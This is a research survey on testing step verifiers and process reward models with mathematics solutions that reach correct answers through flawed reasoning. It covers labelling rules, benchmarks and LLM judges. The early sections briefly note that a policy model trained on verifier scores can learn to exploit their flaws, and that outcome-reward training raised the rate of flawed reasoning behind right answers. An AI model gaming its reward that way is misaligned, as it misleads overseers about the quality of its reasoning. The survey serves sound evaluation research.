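# Correct final answers reached through flawed reasoning as a test of step verifiers

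## Why a right answer with wrong reasoning tests a verifier

Large language models usually solve a mathematics problem by writing out steps that lead to a final answer, and that answer can be right even when a step is wrong. For example, a pupil might simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6 on top and the 6 underneath. The answer is correct, but the method is wrong because the 6 in 16 stands for six units and the 6 in 64 stands for six tens, so the 6 is not a common factor that can be cancelled. The same trick turns 12/24 into 1/4, when the right answer is 1/2. Weisstein's *Anomalous Cancellation* lists exactly four proper fractions with two-digit numerators and denominators for which the trick works: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98.

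Some programs that check the work of language models compare only final answers. Others are step verifiers, which are models trained or prompted to judge the individual steps of a solution. Because right answers and good reasoning usually occur together, a step verifier can look accurate while doing little more than estimating whether the answer is right. Solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning can reveal this problem, because a verifier that relies on the answer will tend to accept the flawed steps.

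Language models produce such solutions too. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes one to a problem about how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model multiplied 3 by 2 to get 6 masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", then multiplied 6 by 2 to get the correct answer, 12. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a tutoring program for a student who needs to see correct steps. The program can easily filter out explanations that end in a wrong answer, but bad explanations that end in the right one are much harder to catch.

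### Checking answers and checking steps

Checking a final answer takes little effort. A program extracts the answer from the model's text, puts it into a standard form and compares it with a reference answer. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Google's Minerva model, used an algebra library for the comparison, so that 1/√3 and √3/3 counted as the same answer. Such programs also make mistakes. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes one that tended to lose information, such as an exponent, as it read an answer.

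The same comparison can train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy model) writes many solutions, each solution receives a reward, and training makes solutions like the higher-reward ones more likely. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a version of this in which a fixed checking function replaces a learned reward model.

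Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that within a year, outcome rewards took language models from poor results to the top of the scale on contests that grade only final answers, such as the American competition AIME. They also name two limits. A model can reach the right answer through faulty logic or a lucky error, as the pupil did with 16/64, and an outcome reward would still give full credit. Many mathematical tasks, especially proofs, also have no final answer to compare.

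A process reward model (PRM) is a step verifier trained to give each step a score that can serve as a reward. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) say that a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, while a value model predicts whether the solution will reach the right answer. Developers often blur this distinction by training PRMs with Monte Carlo labelling, which labels a step by how often completions sampled from that point reach the right final answer. A PRM's score is also a prediction and isn't guaranteed to be correct. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts such predictions with checks that a program carries out by fixed rules, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy model trained directly on PRM scores can learn to exploit their flaws.

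Researchers can also prompt a general language model to judge steps without special training. They call such a model a critic, and the wording of the prompt determines what it should check. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) prompts the critic to audit the reasoning even if the final answer is correct, and to identify the earliest flawed step. The prompt lists random guessing, skipped steps and arithmetic errors among the possible flaws. In one of its prompts, *V1* (2026) instead instructs the critic to give a rating from 1 to 10 based solely on the final answer, with no credit for the quality of the method. A critic that followed the *V1* prompt perfectly would give the pupil's 1/4 a 10, while one that followed the *Beyond Correctness* prompt would mark the cancellation as the first flaw.

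Verifiers are useful even when nobody trains the policy model on their scores. In best-of-N, a model writes N solutions to one problem and the user keeps the one that the verifier scores highest. This requires one score per solution, but a PRM scores each step, so the step scores have to be combined. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiplied the probabilities that each step is correct, so a solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 would get 0.405. They then graded the chosen solution by its final answer. That is a reasonable way to measure how many problems a system gets right, but it cannot show whether the verifier picked good reasoning or a solution whose errors happened to cancel out.

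### The first-error rule

To test the judgement of steps directly, researchers often require the verifier to name the earliest wrong step or say that there is none, a convention that can be called the first-error rule. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 3,400 model-written solutions labelled by human experts, numbers the steps from 0 and requires the verifier to give the position of the earliest error, or −1 if every step is correct.

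One of their examples shows why the rule is to stop at the first error. The problem asks for the whole number n from 0 to 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. After an introductory step 0, step 1 correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°. Step 2 uses a false identity, cos θ = cos(180° − θ), to get cos(−28°). Step 3 says that cos(−28°) = cos 28°, and step 4 answers 28, but the right answer is 152. The first error is plainly step 2, but step 3 is harder to label. It states something true and applies a valid rule, but to a quantity that should not be in the solution, so two careful annotators could reasonably label it differently.

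Research groups have handled these leftover steps differently. Uesato and colleagues labelled everything from the first major mistake onward as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues gave no labels past the first mistake, which reduced the labelling work and made it easier to compare step labels fairly with answer labels. Zhang and colleagues deleted the later steps from their training data to avoid confusing the model.

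### Where the two kinds of checking disagree

A solution can have a right or wrong final answer, and its reasoning can be sound or flawed. A solution is sound if every step follows from the problem and the steps before it. A flawed right-answer solution has a final answer that matches the reference but at least one erroneous or unjustified step. The table sorts the 3,400 solutions of Zheng and colleagues by final answer and reasoning. Its totals are sums of the counts they report for four sets of problems.

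| | Sound reasoning | Flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answer | 1,179 solutions. An answer checker accepts, and a step checker should too. | 521 solutions. An answer checker accepts, but a step checker should reject. |
| Wrong final answer | None kept. An answer checker would reject, and a step checker would accept. | 1,700 solutions. An answer checker rejects, and a step checker should too. |

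Sound reasoning should almost never lead to a wrong answer. If every step follows from the problem, the answer is right, so an apparent exception means that the reference answer is wrong or the annotators missed a mistake. Zheng and colleagues found such cases less than 1 percent of the time and discarded them.

An answer checker, which reads none of the steps, agrees with a perfect step checker about whether a solution contains an error on 2,879 of the 3,400 solutions, or 85 percent. The two disagree only on the 521 solutions that reach a right answer through flawed reasoning. The 85 percent figure can't be generalized to language models as a whole, because Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and flawed right-answer solutions become more common as problems get harder. Whatever the mix, a test with few of these solutions will overrate a verifier that is good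 at guessing answers.

Asking a verifier to locate the error helps somewhat, since one that checks only the final answer can't identify a step. But a wrong answer still shows that the solution contains an error. When a flawed solution reaches the right answer, the answer provides no such clue, so the verifier has to find the fault in the steps themselves. The test also needs sound solutions, because a useless verifier that rejected everything would still catch all 521 flawed ones.

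### Two meanings of "false positive"

Many papers use "false positives" for solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. The name fits because the answer checker returns a positive result for a flawed solution. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) define the term this way in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*. So do Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, who use the cancelled 6s in 16/64 to illustrate a type they call numerical coincidence. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) uses both "false positives" and "false negatives", the latter for solutions that an imperfect answer checker wrongly marks as incorrect.

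Wang and colleagues use "false positive" to mean a solution that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning. When Shao and colleagues write that models have high false-positive rates, they mean that the models, acting as verifiers, accept invalid proofs. The terminology becomes confusing when a verifier is tested on solutions of the first kind, as Wang and colleagues did. A model that wrongly flagged a sound solution as a "false positive" in their test made a false positive in the ordinary statistical sense.

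From here on, a "flawed right-answer solution" is one that reaches the correct final answer through flawed reasoning. This report calls a verifier's mistake a "missed flaw" if the verifier passes a flawed solution or step, and a "false alarm" if it rejects a sound one.

### The first work on supervising steps

Researchers noticed the problem as soon as they began to train verifiers. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and sampled 100 solutions to each training problem. They labelled each solution by its final answer alone and trained a verifier on the labels. They noted briefly that some solutions would reach the right answer by flawed reasoning, so the verifier was trained on some flawed solutions labelled as correct. A year later, Lewkowycz and colleagues stated the problem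 more directly. They could check Minerva's answers automatically, but not its chain of reasoning. They read a sample of 100 solutions by hand and found that right answers with flawed reasoning were uncommon overall but more frequent on the harder problems.

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind measured wrong answers and flawed reasoning separately. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model answers wrongly. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. A model trained to imitate human-written solutions had a final-answer error of 22.3 percent and a trace error of 11.4 percent. One trained by reinforcement learning on final answers had nearly the same final-answer error, 23.5 percent, but a trace error of 19.8 percent. The gap in trace error is less certain than it looks, because human raters often disagreed about which steps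 were wrong. The trace errors rose to 18.0 and 31.7 percent if one rater's objection was enough, and fell to 4.8 and 7.9 percent if both raters had to object.

The same paper compared two ways of training a reward model: outcome supervision, which labels each step by whether the final answer was right, and process supervision, which uses human labels of whether the steps so far are correct. The reward model trained on outcomes agreed with the human step labels 85 percent of the time, but with labels based on the final answer, the kind it was trained on, only 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model found it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer. They caution that this may be peculiar to problems like these, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. Even so, the result means that knowing how developers labelled the training data is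 not enough to tell what a verifier checks.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI applied process supervision on a much larger scale and to harder problems, from the MATH competition dataset. Human labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, producing PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. In best-of-N selection, a PRM trained on PRM800K picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2 percent of 500 test problems, more than either an outcome-supervised model or a majority vote did.

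Because the large models had learned from different data, Lightman and colleagues also trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions and varied only the labels. Small models trained on step-by-step labels from the large process reward model (PRM) did best, followed by those trained on the large PRM's single label for each solution, and then those trained on labels from checking the final answer. The researchers attribute the gap between the last two to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, which the answer check marks as correct. They add that MATH may overstate this weakness compared with other subjects.

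But PRM800K contains few such solutions. Human labels were expensive, so Lightman and colleagues mostly showed labellers solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the PRM was then certain to be wrong about at least one step. In the small-scale experiments, a similar selection method made the data about 2.6 times as efficient. But it meant that a flawed solution that the PRM rated highly would rarely reach a labeller if its final answer was right.

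## Deciding what counts as a flaw

Suppose a problem asks for |x|, and a model calculates x = −5 when the correct value is 5. The final answer, 5, is still right. The solution contains a wrong step, so it fits the definition of a flawed right-answer solution, but some researchers let their annotators ignore such slips. Research groups also disagree about missing justifications and about errors that the model later corrects. Their choices affect which solutions a test includes and how common flaws appear to be.

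### The rules in use

Zheng and colleagues told their annotators to look for four kinds of error. Mathematical errors include wrong calculations and misapplied formulas, while logical errors include invalid deductions and unwarranted assumptions. Conceptual errors are misunderstandings of a concept or of the problem. Completeness errors are missing conditions, constraints or justifications that affect the solution's validity. Annotators could also use their own expertise to identify errors outside the list. They recorded the location of the first error but not its kind, because Zheng and colleagues thought that sorting errors by kind was intractable.

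Wang and colleagues have similar categories for logical, calculation and conceptual errors. Their remaining category is the jump in reasoning, where a model skips essential steps and goes straight to the final answer. In one of their examples, a Llama model answered a competition problem without showing any intermediate calculation. In another, which they class as a logical error, the model assumed that f(0) = 1, f(1) = 1 and f(1/2) = −1 without saying why. Their most important difference from Zheng and colleagues is that they let annotators disregard minor errors that do not affect the final answer.

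Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, set a stricter standard for MathOlympiadEval, a collection of 204 competition problems with model-written solutions. They call the reasoning correct only if the whole solution is sound, so even harmless slips count as flaws. Annotators sorted the errors into guessed solutions, circular reasoning, mishandled inequalities, calculation errors and other logical fallacies.

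Mang and colleagues made their list by reading solutions from a small model they had trained on outcome rewards. They found 131 flaws of six types.

| Type of flaw | What the model does | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Applies an operation without checking that it is allowed | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Uses an invalid method that happens to give the right number | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Infers a general rule from a few cases | 21 |
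| Miracle steps | Jumps from confused or invalid steps to a correct expression | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Adds an unproved assumption that happens to hold | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Makes an error that does not change the answer | 15 |

This list is organised partly by how the answer came out correct despite the flaw, while the other three are organised by what is wrong with the step. Guo and colleagues would class the sign error in the opening example as a calculation error, while Mang and colleagues would class it as outcome irrelevance, so counts of error types from different papers are not comparable.

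### Hard cases

The table applies the four sets of written rules to seven difficult cases. The researchers do not discuss every case, so some entries are inferences from their definitions.

| Case | Zheng and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Mang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An absolute value hides a sign error | Flaw | Annotators may ignore it | Flaw | Flaw |
| The model divides by x without excluding zero | Flaw if it affects validity | Annotators may ignore it if minor | Flaw unless the problem excludes zero | Flaw |
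| The model assumes that the extremal triangle is equilateral | Flaw | Flaw | Flaw | Flaw |
| A step is true but its proof is missing | Flaw if the gap affects validity | Flaw if the missing part is essential | Flaw if the step does not follow from earlier ones | Flaw if the step is an unproved assumption or a leap |
| Two errors cancel | Flaw | Flaw | Flaw | Flaw |
| The model checks a pattern only for n = 1, 2, 3 | Flaw | Flaw | Flaw | Flaw |
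| The model later repairs its error | Flaw | Annotators may ignore it | Flaw, if they apply the definition literally | No flaw |

Dividing by x can be an error, or it can be a valid step that lacks a justification. If a problem asks for the largest solution of x² = 2x, dividing both sides by x gives the right answer, 2, but loses the solution x = 0, so the claim that x must be 2 is false. If the problem says that x is positive, the same division is valid and only a remark is missing. Mang and colleagues count even a missing remark as a flaw. Their instructions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they used as an automatic judge, list replacing log(x²) with 2 log x without first stating that x is positive, even though they point out that the equation may already contain log x and so rule out other values.

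The equilateral triangle is an easier case because the solution gives no reason for the assumption. If the model had cited the theorem that the equilateral triangle has the largest area of all triangles inscribed in a given circle, the step would have been true, with its proof omitted. Most contest markers would accept the citation unless the problem was to prove that theorem. None of the four sets of rules specifies which results a solution may cite, so annotators have to decide what a reader can take for granted. Miracle steps are the extreme case. In one example from Mang and colleagues, a model made two failed guesses at a pair of functions and then wrote down the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, with no derivation.

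Two errors that cancel are harder to excuse than one harmless slip, because either alone would have changed the answer. Wang and colleagues say that a calculation error shows a lack of precision even if another error offsets it. Mang and colleagues put cancelling miscalculations under outcome irrelevance, but have a separate category, numerical coincidence, for a wholly wrong method that gives the right number. In one of their examples, the answer is the sum of a probability's numerator and denominator. The correct probability is 7/22 and the wrong method gives 9/20, but both sums are 29.

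Checking a few cases can lead to a true conclusion without proving it. A model might check that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3 and conclude that it is always even. One more line would prove this, since n² + n = n(n + 1) and one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even. Without that line, the reasoning is no better than concluding that n² + n + 41 is always prime because it is prime for every whole number n from 1 to 39. At n = 40, it equals 41², which is not prime.

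### Errors that the model later repairs

The first-error rule suits short solutions such as those of Zheng and colleagues, which average between five and nine steps. It works best when an error persists to the end, but reasoning models write long traces in which they often correct themselves.

*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model takes 11 steps to work out which of five runners had the second-highest average speed, given their distances and times. Briana ran 4 units of distance in 2.5 units of time, a speed of 1.6. In step 5, the model divided time by distance and got 0.625, so it ranked Carla second in steps 6 and 7. In step 8, it rechecked the speeds but repeated the mistake and confirmed the wrong result. It recognised the error in step 9, corrected Briana's speed to 1.6, and finished with the right answer, Briana.

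Yang and colleagues label such traces with two rules. Under error propagation, a step is wrong if it builds on an earlier error without correcting it or introducing a new approach. Under error cessation, a step is right if it corrects the error or introduces a new, error-free approach. Steps 5 to 8 are therefore wrong and the other seven are right.

Other rules give quite different labels to the same trace. An annotator following the first-error rule would mark step 5 and stop. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels prefixes, each running from the start of a solution to a given step. Every prefix that includes step 5 would be labeled wrong because it contains an error, even the prefix ending with the step that makes the correction. Mang and colleagues tell their judge that self-corrected errors are part of the model's thinking and do not count as errors, so the whole solution would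 pass.

Monte Carlo labelling will also give a flawed step a good label if the completions sampled after it often correct the mistake. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, object that a step's correctness should not depend on how well some model recovers from it. They use a language model to find completions that succeed by explicitly correcting the step, and they stop counting those as successes for that step. For completions written by one Qwen model, this raised the labels' accuracy, measured against human labels, from 61 to 68 percent.

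Xie and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, count a wrong step as wrong even if the model corrects it later. Mang and colleagues instead judge whether the solution as a whole is acceptable. Both positions are reasonable, and a dataset can follow both by labeling the steps separately from the whole solution.

A verifier can look good or bad depending on whether solutions with repaired errors count as flawed. Yang and colleagues tested three PRMs on two sets of solutions with right answers, one with no errors and one with errors that the solving model had repaired. They treated acceptance as the correct verdict on both sets.

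| PRM | Correct verdicts on error-free solutions | Correct verdicts on repaired solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

By this standard, MathShepherd raised false alarms on 73 percent of the repaired solutions. If repaired errors counted as flaws, those rejections would be correct.

There is only weak evidence that labels past the first error make a better PRM. Yang and colleagues trained one PRM with those labels and one without, then used each to choose among 64 solutions per problem. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems was 79.2 percent with the extra labels and 78.0 percent without them. On the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems, the results differed by one problem. When they trained the PRM without the extra labels on more solutions to make up for the missing step labels, the gap on MATH disappeared.

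Yang and colleagues' labelling instructions also bring back the answer check by requiring the judge to mark the last step as correct if its answer matches the reference, whatever came before. A solution with an unrepaired error would therefore end in a step labelled correct if the answer happened to be right. In best-of-N, they rank solutions by the PRM's score for that last step.

Annotators also need to be sure that a repair took place. Words such as "wait" or "let me check" are not enough, since the check in step 8 above confirmed the mistake. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped 1,260 traces as networks that link each step to the earlier steps it draws on. Of the steps that reasoning models went on to criticise, 45.6 percent were correct. Explicit corrections were more reliable, raising the share of correct steps from about 64 percent to 84 percent, but many of them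 must have replaced a step that was already right.

Some false statements are deliberate. In a proof by contradiction, the solver assumes something false to show that it leads to an impossible result. Lee and colleagues found 161 such patterns, along with 2,514 in which the model tried one possibility after another. They argue that evaluators should treat these assumptions differently from ordinary errors. The same reasoning supports leniency towards repaired errors, because in both cases the model no longer asserts the false statement by the end of the solution.

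### Validity, completeness and causal role

Many disagreements about flaws come from mixing up three properties. A step is valid if it follows from the problem and the steps before it. A solution is complete if it includes every condition and justification a reader needs. A step has a causal role if it helped produce the final answer.

If the problem says that x is positive, dividing by x is valid, but a solution that never mentions the condition may be incomplete. Completeness also depends on writing style. Mang and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's o4-mini tended to write very short solutions, which made its reasoning harder to assess and may have raised its measured rate of flaws.

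In *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) test whether verifiers can detect redundant steps, but they note that redundancy does not affect correctness. They treat circular logic as a form of redundancy in which the reasoning loops back to an earlier step. Guo and colleagues use "circular reasoning" for an argument that assumes what it is supposed to prove. Such an argument gives no support for its conclusion, while a loop may only add unnecessary text.

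Outside mathematics, whether a step is valid also depends on the source material. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) studies tasks in which a model reasons from documents or a set of rules, and separates errors of deduction from errors of factual grounding. A step can follow logically from an earlier claim that appears nowhere in the document.

Mang and colleagues describe two solutions that show why causal role matters. In the problem, each round reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. One model mistook each of the three operations for a full round, so it reversed only two rounds instead of six. It still got the right answer because any two rounds bring a point back to where it was. Another model worked out this property and used it correctly to find the answer, but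 then wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3) in an unnecessary final check.

Mang and colleagues give both solutions the same label, "flawed", even though the first answer depends on the error and the second model made its error after it had established the answer.

Lee and colleagues used their networks to measure how often an error matters in this sense. In traces from reasoning models, 79.6 percent of erroneous steps had no connection to the final answer. Another 14.4 percent contributed to a wrong answer, and 6.0 percent served as premises for a right one. These are shares of steps, so they do not measure how many solutions are flawed. They are also estimates, because language models labelled the errors and drew the links.

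The links between steps describe the written argument, which may differ from the process inside the model. Lee and colleagues compared the links with a measure of how much a later step changes when the model cannot see an earlier one. That measure predicted the links little better than choosing the nearest steps. A model might also recall an answer and write a valid derivation for it, and annotators could not tell this from the text. A test of step verifiers should therefore rely on validity and completeness, and treat each error's role in the written argument as extra information.

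### A labelling guide

The following rules keep these properties separate and can be used with both short solutions and long traces.

1. Judge each step from the problem and the earlier steps. Do not use the final answer as evidence that a step is correct.
2. Mark a step as invalid if it is false or does not follow. Include harmless slips, and mark both errors when two cancel.
3. Mark a step as unjustified if it needs a reason that the solution does not give. Before labelling starts, agree on which standard results a solution may cite and how small a gap a reader can fill.
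4. Accept a temporary assumption if the solution presents it as one. Mark an error if the solution later treats it as an established fact.
5. If the model repairs an error, keep the wrong label on the original step and on the steps that build on it. Return to normal labels at the step that corrects the error or starts a new approach.
6. Record whether the written argument for the final answer uses each wrong step.
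7. Call the solution flawed if any invalid or unjustified step remains unrepaired. Count solutions with only repaired errors separately, and do the same for solutions whose only errors are harmless.

For the first-error rule, annotators should record both the earliest error of any kind and the earliest error that the model never repairs. Researchers can then score a verifier under either convention without collecting new labels.

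Under these rules, the division by x is invalid if it loses a possible value of x. If the problem already excludes zero, the division is acceptable as long as the annotators have agreed that readers can infer that x is nonzero without being told. The sign error makes a solution flawed but harmless, so only a strict count includes it.

Mang and colleagues counted 131 flaws, but that total depends on what counts as a flaw. Leaving out the 15 errors that were irrelevant to the outcome would reduce it to 116, a fall of 11 percent. Also leaving out the 34 neglected preconditions would reduce it to 82, a total fall of 37 percent. The number of flawed solutions would fall by less if some solutions contained flaws of several types.

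Judges can also disagree about the same solutions. Of 859 solutions with correct answers, human annotators flagged 304 (35 percent) as flawed, while Gemini flagged 388 (45 percent). Gemini flagged 93 solutions that the humans had passed and passed only 9 that the humans had flagged. Some of the 93 may be mistakes by Gemini rather than signs of a stricter standard.

The choice of rule also affects how much a model seems to improve. Mang and colleagues compared their outcome-trained model with one rewarded for its reasoning. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, but errors irrelevant to the outcome rose from 67 to 118, a rise they attribute to longer and more detailed solutions. Across four of the six types of flaw, including these two, the total fell from 687 to 448, or 35 percent. Without the errors irrelevant to the outcome, it fell from 620 to 330, or 47 percent.

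## Collecting and labelling test cases

Solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning take a lot of work to collect, because comparing final answers cannot separate them from sound solutions. Researchers usually choose problems, sample solutions from several models, keep those with right answers, split them into steps, label the steps and settle disagreements over the labels. The set also needs sound solutions to the same problems as controls. The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues is a useful example, although they built it to test error detection in general.

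### Choosing problems and sampling solutions

Hard problems produce far more test cases. Zheng and colleagues took problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators found flawed reasoning in 7 of 200 right-answer solutions to GSM8K problems and in 259 of 500 to Omni-MATH problems. A right-answer solution to an Omni-MATH problem was therefore about 15 times as likely to be a usable case as one to a GSM8K problem.

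Mang and colleagues built a more extreme set of 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never by sound reasoning. Choosing questions this way finds flawed solutions efficiently, but the same model cannot supply sound solutions to use as controls. The researchers also dropped five problems from their main human evaluation because one depended on a diagram and the other four were too hard for the annotators or had solutions the annotators could not confidently interpret.

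Sampling from several models makes it less likely that a verifier will score well just because it is familiar with how one model writes. Zheng and colleagues used twelve Qwen and Llama models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, and left the less accurate ones out of the two olympiad-level sets. Wang and colleagues built a set of 453 cases from four models, using reward models to help select each solution from 256 samples. These cases are a demanding test because they had already passed one verifier, but for the same reason they don't represent the models' ordinary output.

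Zheng and colleagues next had a Qwen model compare the final answers with the reference answers, then chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers, taking 200 of each for GSM8K and 500 of each for the other sets. This balance gives a verifier plenty of both kinds, but the sample no longer shows how often the models answer correctly. It also means that 200 of the 207 erroneous GSM8K solutions have wrong answers, so a score on that group barely measures how well a verifier catches flawed solutions with right answers. Researchers interested only in such cases can limit annotation to solutions with right answers.

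### Cutting solutions into steps

Some models put nearly every line in its own paragraph, while others pack several deductions into one. This affects the first-error rule, because a verifier is more likely to pick the right step by luck when a solution has fewer steps.

Zheng and colleagues removed all the line breaks from the solutions and asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to put in new ones without changing the text. The model changed the content of fewer than 0.5 percent of solutions, and they removed those whose final answer had changed. This check would miss a change if the model corrected a wrong step in a solution that already had the right answer, because the final answer would stay the same. Comparing the original and reformatted texts with all spaces and line breaks removed would catch such changes.

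### Labelling and settling disagreements

The annotators had doctoral-level mathematical expertise and had to pass an examination, but they still hesitated over labels when they were unsure how to solve the problem. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave them reference solutions, but told them to check every step of the model's work. Three experts labelled each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three had given the same label. Solutions that still lacked three matching labels were discarded. In total, about 30 percent of solutions were discarded during annotation.

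For Omni-MATH, the first three experts agreed on 47.8 percent of the erroneous solutions and 80.1 percent of the sound ones. For GSM8K, the figures were 66.7 and 95.9 percent. These percentages cover only the solutions kept in the benchmark. Across all four sets, the first three experts agreed on about 66 percent of the kept solutions, or about 46 percent of all the solutions they labelled if 30 percent were discarded.

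Part of the gap between erroneous and sound solutions comes from the voting rule. Experts who think a solution is sound all give the same label, −1, but experts who see an error must also agree on where it first occurs. If five experts place the first error at steps 2, 2, 3, 4 and 6, the solution is discarded because no step has three votes, even though all five think it is flawed. If three experts find no error and the other two each mark one, the solution counts as sound. One or two experts marked an error in 48 of the 241 Omni-MATH solutions labelled sound.

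Discarding solutions that annotators disagree on makes the labels cleaner but the test easier, since it removes many borderline cases. Zheng and colleagues warn that the discarded solutions may come from especially hard problems, which would skew the test set, and that some labels may still be wrong. A better rule for this purpose would have annotators vote separately on whether a solution is flawed and where its first error is. A solution that everyone considers flawed could then stay in the set even if annotators disagree about where the first error is.

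Annotators can also settle disagreements by discussing them. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 records of language models using tools such as search engines. Two annotators labelled every step as correct, neutral or wrong, and agreed on 89.1 percent of steps before discussing the rest. Discussion avoids throwing away hard cases, but a confident annotator who is wrong can persuade one who is right. Publishing the annotators' original labels alongside the final ones would let other researchers test verifiers separately on disputed and undisputed cases.

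The controls should be sound solutions to the same problems, preferably by the same models. Otherwise a verifier could score well by detecting that a problem is hard or that a weak model wrote the solution. Zheng and colleagues balanced their set by answer, which does not guarantee that each flawed solution is paired with a sound one to the same problem. Where no sound solution exists, an expert can repair the flawed one. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) similarly has a model correct a student's solution while keeping the student's approach. The steps of the corrected version match the original more closely than those of a reference solution do, so the first mistake is easier to see.

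### Natural and inserted errors

Researchers can insert flaws into solutions instead of searching for them. Song and colleagues took correct solutions from PRM800K and asked GPT-4o to rewrite each with a particular kind of error, such as a contradiction between steps or a missing condition. They filtered out badly structured results, then had five volunteers check 10 percent of the rest. The volunteers judged more than 92 percent of these to be plausible solutions containing the intended error. The benchmark has 6,216 cases, with about 750 for each of eight kinds of error and 165 sound solutions that approach problems in different ways. If the sample is representative, up to about 500 cases could fail the same check.

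One of their examples shows how an insertion can go wrong. The problem is to find the product of four terms containing cosines. The original steps correctly reduce it to sin²(π/8) × sin²(3π/8), which equals 1/8. The altered solution then introduces the formula for a sum of sines, which doesn't help with a product, and makes an arithmetic mistake in step 12. It then gives the correct value, 1/8, without deriving it, and ends with the remark that "the mistake didn't change the value of x".

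This solution reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning, but the flaw is acknowledged in the text, so a verifier needs almost no mathematics to spot it. The labels are also questionable because they mark every step from 8 to 15 as wrong. Steps 9 to 11 are irrelevant but not invalid, since they state a true formula and apply it correctly. The first false equation is in step 12.

Inserted errors are still useful for controlled comparisons because the original solution serves as a close control. Researchers can also include equal numbers of each kind of error to find out whether a verifier notices contradictions but not missing conditions. However, an inserted error often changes the final answer, so researchers need to select the cases where it is still right. They also cannot use inserted errors to estimate how often a verifier will fail on what models actually write. Inserted errors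 can even occur at different steps from the errors models make. The first error comes at step 7.8 on average in Song and colleagues' set, while errors in Zheng and colleagues' set are concentrated in the first few steps.

Natural errors include the guesses and gaps that models actually produce, but some kinds will be rare, and the collection goes out of date as models change. It makes sense to use natural errors for the main score and inserted errors to find out which kinds of flaw a verifier misses.

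### Labelling with a language model

Expert labels are expensive, so many researchers use a language model as the judge. They mainly check the judge by comparing its labels with human ones on a sample. Mang and colleagues did this for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 859 solutions mentioned earlier and report an F1 score of 0.90. F1 combines precision (the share of the judge's positive labels that are correct) with recall (the share of actual positives it finds).

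But that score treats sound solutions as the positives. If flawed solutions are the positives instead, the same counts give a recall of 97 percent, a precision of 76 percent and an F1 of 0.85. That precision is hard to reconcile with their remark that Gemini makes "very few spurious accusations". The results also depend heavily on the problems, as the table shows (AMC is a set of American school competitions).

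| Problem set | Flawed according to humans | Flagged by Gemini | Flags that humans agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 29 of 71 | 36 | 28 (78%) |
| AMC | 107 of 236 | 122 | 105 (86%) |
| MATH | 44 of 316 | 94 | 44 (47%) |
| OlympiadBench | 124 of 236 | 136 | 118 (87%) |
| All | 304 of 859 | 388 | 295 (76%) |

On MATH, more than half of the solutions Gemini flagged were ones that humans considered sound, because flaws were much rarer there than in the other sets. Gemini flagged 18 percent of the sound MATH solutions, within its range of 13 to 19 percent across the four sets. A judge validated on hard problems can therefore give poor labels on easy ones.

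These figures suggest that Gemini could screen the solutions first and experts could then check the ones it flags, since a flag alone doesn't confirm a flaw. Humans accepted 98 percent of the solutions that Gemini passed, so those could serve as controls after a spot check. If experts had read only the flagged solutions, they would have avoided more than half of the reading and missed very few flawed ones.

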